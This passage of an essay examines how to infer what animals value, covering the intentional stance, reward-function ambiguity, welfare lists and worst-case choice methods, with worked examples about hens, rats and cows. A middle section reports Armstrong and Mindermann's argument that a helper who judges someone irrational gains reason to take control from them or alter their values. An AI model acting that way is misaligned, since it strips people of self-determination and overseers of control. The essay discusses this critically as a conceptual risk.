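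Dennett's method, the intentional stance, treats the animal as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever serves those desires, given those beliefs. For people, the basic desires are survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as necessary. Dennett thinks that if this method predicts something's behavior reliably and in detail, then it really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. He adds that whether the method succeeds is an objective fact, even though we are free not to use it.

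If Dennett is right, we can dismiss the negated mouse, even though it would behave like an ordinary mouse. Under his method, we attribute to an animal desires for what it believes is good for it, and we attribute harmful desires only when we have a special explanation. The claim that animals tend to pursue what they value is then part of what we mean by valuing, so it couldn't turn out to be false of mice.

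Dennett's method is less helpful with the rat at the fork, which may be impatient or may not look far enough ahead. He accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good, and that sometimes there is no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants. He considers this negligible for human beings because they are so complex, and he uses a thermostat to explain why. We could say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. By this standard, a cow's wants should be much more definite than those of a worm steering toward 20°C.

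Dennett also thinks that language makes desires more specific. Without it, we could hardly attribute to anyone a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. If he is right, a mouse's desires may be less precise than an estimate that gives its reward at every maze junction to two decimal places.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to the "infatuation with idealized rationality" in Dennett's theory and wants a version without it. The objection matters for animals that seem to make large mistakes. If we have to assume rationality, we will tend to conclude that the starlings wanted their useless information, even if they were only miscounting time. Stich also describes Dennett's example of two robots that behave just like a woman called Mary, although one runs a very different program from hers. Dennett would attribute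 the same beliefs and desires to all three. By the same reasoning, brain recordings could help us predict what an animal will do, but they couldn't show that two animals with identical behavior wanted different things.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held a stricter view, that we can interpret someone only by assuming they are largely rational and mostly right about the world. He also argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs. *Davidson on Believers* disputes his conclusion that other animals have no beliefs or desires, citing the complex things animals can do. Davidson did not deny that animals have cognitive abilities. But if he was right, a cow has no desires for a reward function to represent, and our estimate of that function just summarizes how the cow moves. People who cared about the cow would have to consider its feelings instead.

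A realist would say that the mouse either likes water or hates it, whether or not anyone can find out. One commenter on Armstrong's story defended this view by arguing that they knew their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of their brain had to contain that information. Armstrong, who regards preferences as an interpretation rather than a fact, replied that we would still need to label parts of the simulation, for example as a pleasure center. The commenter then accepted that someone would have to specify which part of the simulation "feels like" it has values.

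A realist thinks there is a true reward function and that our normative assumptions about it may be false. The negated mouse is far-fetched but possible, and a keeper who gave it water every day would be harming it without ever finding out. Still, Dennett and the realist would both give the mouse water. They would disagree more about the worm, because the realist would keep looking for evidence of what it values after Dennett had decided there was none left to find.

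### What an animal wants and what is good for it

Even if we knew an animal's reward function, we would still have to decide whether to give the animal what it wants or what is good for it. Ziesche considers how several options from the philosopher Iason Gabriel apply to animals. An AI system could do what an animal intends, which would require some way of communicating with it. It could also follow the preferences that the animal's behavior reveals, or serve the animal's interests, which can conflict with its preferences.

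Suppose a dog finds some chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. The dog values eating it at 5 and being ill the next day at −20. If the dog gives the next day a weight of 0.5, eating the chocolate leaves it 5 worse off by its own standards, and it eats only because it doesn't foresee the illness. Taking the chocolate away then gives the dog what it values. But if the next day has a weight of only 0.1, eating leaves the dog 3 better off, so it would eat the chocolate even if it foresaw the illness. Its owner would still take the chocolate away to protect its health, even though this goes against the dog's values. Most people would approve, and no test of the dog's preferences could show that they were wrong.

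Welfare scientists often begin with the animal's condition rather than its choices. One list that Ziesche cites covers hunger and thirst, a difficult environment, disease and injury, restricted behavior, and states such as fear and pain. Scientists can use such a list to identify harms that an animal doesn't foresee. But a farmer can't use it to determine whether a cow is better off in a clean stall or in a field where it can move around but may catch parasites. The farmer could open the gate and see which the cow chooses, or could decide that health matters more.

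Ziesche also assumes that every species values self-preservation, and concludes that saving endangered species must be a priority. This doesn't follow. A frog that jumps away from a heron is trying to save itself, and we have no reason to think it cares whether there will be frogs in a hundred years. People may have good reasons to save the species, but they can't infer those reasons from the frog's reward function.

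*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences adequately represent even human values. It argues that people construct some of their preferences, and that some of their values can't be measured on a common scale. Both points could apply to animals. The farmed mink may not have had any preference about swimming until they tried it. And if a cow's fear and hunger have no common scale, any single reward function will still put them on one.

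### When a helper overrides an animal

A helper who decides that someone is irrational has a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if people are irrational, the robot that serves them best will be one that takes control from them. People who plan badly get less than they could, and the robot can make up the difference. The lower the robot's estimate of their planning ability, the greater the expected benefit of ignoring their choices.

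Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behavior leads to high regret. Manipulative advertising is a mild example, and coercive brain surgery is an extreme one. Because the definition has no neutral starting point, it oddly also counts a helper as overriding someone when it fails to make them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have not yet captured ideas such as "mental integrity" and "self-determination".

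In the example of the rat at the fork, the argument for taking over succeeds easily. Closing the left arm leaves the short-sighted rat 1.07 better off and the impatient rat 0.21 worse off. If the rat must be one or the other, and a pellet matters equally to both, closing the arm is better on average once the chance that the rat is short-sighted reaches about 17 percent. A helper who is 80 percent sure that the rat knows what it is doing should therefore still close the arm.

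People who look after animals routinely override their choices, often rightly. A vet holds down a struggling cat to vaccinate it because the cat can't know what the injection prevents. But almost any animal looks short-sighted to someone who plans years ahead, so a keeper could use the same reasoning to justify never letting a hen outside, where a fox might catch it. Weighing the hen's safety against its lost hours in the yard works only if the keeper has estimated the value of those hours correctly. The comparison also leaves out the hen's loss of control, unless someone adds that to its reward function.

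A helper may also want to change what an animal values. Suppose a cow's life at pasture is worth 10 to it, and a drug would make it stand in a stall all day as if it wanted nothing else. The helper thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the cow's values would stay the same, in which case life in the stall would be worth only 2. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the drug would give the cow new values that are very easy to satisfy, in which case life in the stall would be worth 200. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 11.9, which is more than 10, so the helper gives the cow the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God even if his existence is improbable, because the reward would be so large.

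In a newsletter post about AI, the animal advocacy organization Anima International mentions a similar possibility, that future systems could offer us farm animals bred or engineered to enjoy life in factory farms. Such an animal would never have had other values, so nobody would be overriding its reward function. Someone who objected would need a different reason, such as a belief that a good life for a cow involves more than getting what it wants.

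### Choosing when several rewards remain

Even after making every assumption they can defend, observers will usually have several candidate reward functions left. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most methods pick one of these arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the option with the smallest possible loss in the worst case:

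choose x to minimize max over r of L(r, x)

Here r ranges over the candidate rewards, and L(r, x) is our loss from choosing x if r were the true reward. For the choices below, this loss is the regret.

Suppose a keeper has room in a henhouse for either a dust bath or a high perch, and two accounts of what the hens value fit everything the keeper knows.

| | Value of dust bath | Value of perch | Loss if the keeper builds the dust bath | Loss if the keeper builds the perch |
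|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case | | | 2 | 4 |

The keeper should build the dust bath, because its worst possible loss is 2, compared with 4 for the other option. If the keeper could switch between the two, offering the dust bath on two days out of three would reduce the worst average loss to 1.33. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision. If this loss is too large, they recommend collecting more data or, if that isn't possible, accepting a weaker guarantee.

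The method requires a common scale for the candidates. If we tripled all the values in candidate B, the hens' order of preference would stay the same, but building the dust bath could now lose 6, so the keeper should build the perch. Assuming softmax choice with a known β would fix the scale. Without that assumption, the keeper has to choose the scale, and the decision may depend on it.

The method can't choose between the two options if the negatives of both candidates stay in the set. Under −A, the dust bath is worth −10 and the perch −6, so building the dust bath loses 4. Building the perch also loses 4, under A, so the options are tied. The same tie occurs in any set that contains the negative of each of its members. If the dust bath is better than the perch by d under one candidate, the difference is −d under its negative, so the worst loss for either option is the largest absolute value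 of d in the set. Learning more about A doesn't break the tie, because behavior that fits A fits −A equally well. Alternating between the two options each day would reduce the worst average loss to 2, half of the maximum, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound.

A third option can make the advice even stranger. Suppose the keeper could build a small dust bath with a low perch, whose value is exactly halfway between those of the other two options under every candidate. Its worst loss is 2, so the advice is to build it, only because it can't be very good or very bad. A similar problem arises if the keeper wants a single estimate of what hens value. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust estimate may not be one of the candidates. If the only candidates are A and −A, the estimate that stays closest to both is zero everywhere, which would mean that the hens want nothing.

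If we assume that hens tend to choose what they like, we can rule out −A and −B, and the dust bath is again the better choice. The keeper doesn't have to be certain of this assumption. With a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of −A, building the dust bath instead of the perch gains 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 on average. Lazzati and Metelli's rule doesn't use probabilities, and the keeper can't infer these from the hens' behavior, so the keeper would be relying on judgment with or without them.

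### Letting the animal choose

A keeper with enough room could build both and let each hen choose. A hen that picks the better option 80 percent of the time loses 0.8 on average if candidate A is true and 0.4 if B is true. Both losses are smaller than the worst-case loss from any decision the keeper could make alone. The hen can also respond to things the keeper doesn't notice, such as an itch or a cold draft.

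Letting hens choose freely still depends on the assumption that they choose what they like. Under −A, a hen that picked each option as often as before would pick the worse one 80 percent of the time and lose 3.2. It also depends on the hen's planner. The short-sighted rat chooses freely at the fork and still picks the worse arm. Free choice is safest when an animal has tried all the options and feels the consequences soon, so it is a bad way to decide about a slow poison.

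Keepers can also prefer decisions they can undo. They can take down a useless perch, but they can't restore a body part they have cut off. Waiting helps if later experiments could show, for example, whether an animal is impatient or short-sighted. It won't help with the sign of the reward, because no later choice could reveal that. Undoing a decision may also do harm. The mink showed signs of stress when researchers blocked their pool, so anyone who offers a pool as an experiment should be prepared to keep it.

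### Who should set the assumptions

Ziesche would give an AI system raw data instead of human conclusions because many people profit from a particular answer about what animals value. But the system also needs a planner, which raw data can't provide, so someone still has to choose the planner or the method the system uses to choose one. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that any division of behavior into a planner and a reward function contains information about the person who made it, including their culture, their personality and how the question was presented to them.

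Suppose an egg producer opens the doors of a henhouse. If the hens stay inside, the producer can say that they like it there, and if they go out, that they don't understand the danger from foxes. An animal advocate could say that hens that go out want to be free and that hens that stay inside have never learned what they are missing. Each of these explanations might be true. As a partial remedy, both sides could state before the test how they will interpret each result. Independent researchers could then report the estimated values under several planners to show which conclusions depend on the choice of planner.

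A post from Anima International discusses which values people should build into AI systems and which questions they should leave to more capable systems. If intelligent beings tend to converge on the same moral truths, building in our present opinions could do great harm. If they don't, we have no reason to expect later systems to reach better conclusions than ours. The post expresses doubt that intelligence is enough to reach better moral conclusions, because many highly intelligent people who care about fairness give almost no weight to animals.

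The post suggests fixing a few general values, such as extending compassion to every being that can suffer, and leaving the quantitative questions for later. It also considers training AI systems on cases where the answer seems clear. For example, a system that buys eggs for a company should be willing to pay a reasonable amount more for eggs from hens with better lives. But to apply this, someone has to know which hens have better lives. A more capable system could predict hens' behavior more accurately, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer that predicts it perfectly.

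Anima International would leave some questions about the size of animals' concerns for later. It cites research that puts a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering at anywhere from 0.005 to 1.031 times a human's, with a median of about half. We can't use a hen's choices to settle such comparisons, or even to tell whether its life is worth living. As an illustration, the post gives a 10 percent probability that hens in battery cages have lives that are good on balance. Suppose a day in the cage is worth −1 to a hen and a day in a yard is worth 1. If we add 2 to both, the cage is worth 1 and the yard 3, and the hen will prefer the yard just as strongly, as long as its choices don't affect how long it lives. But life in the cage is worse than no life in the first case and worth living in the second. People have to decide where zero is, and egg producers and their critics both have a stake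 in that decision.
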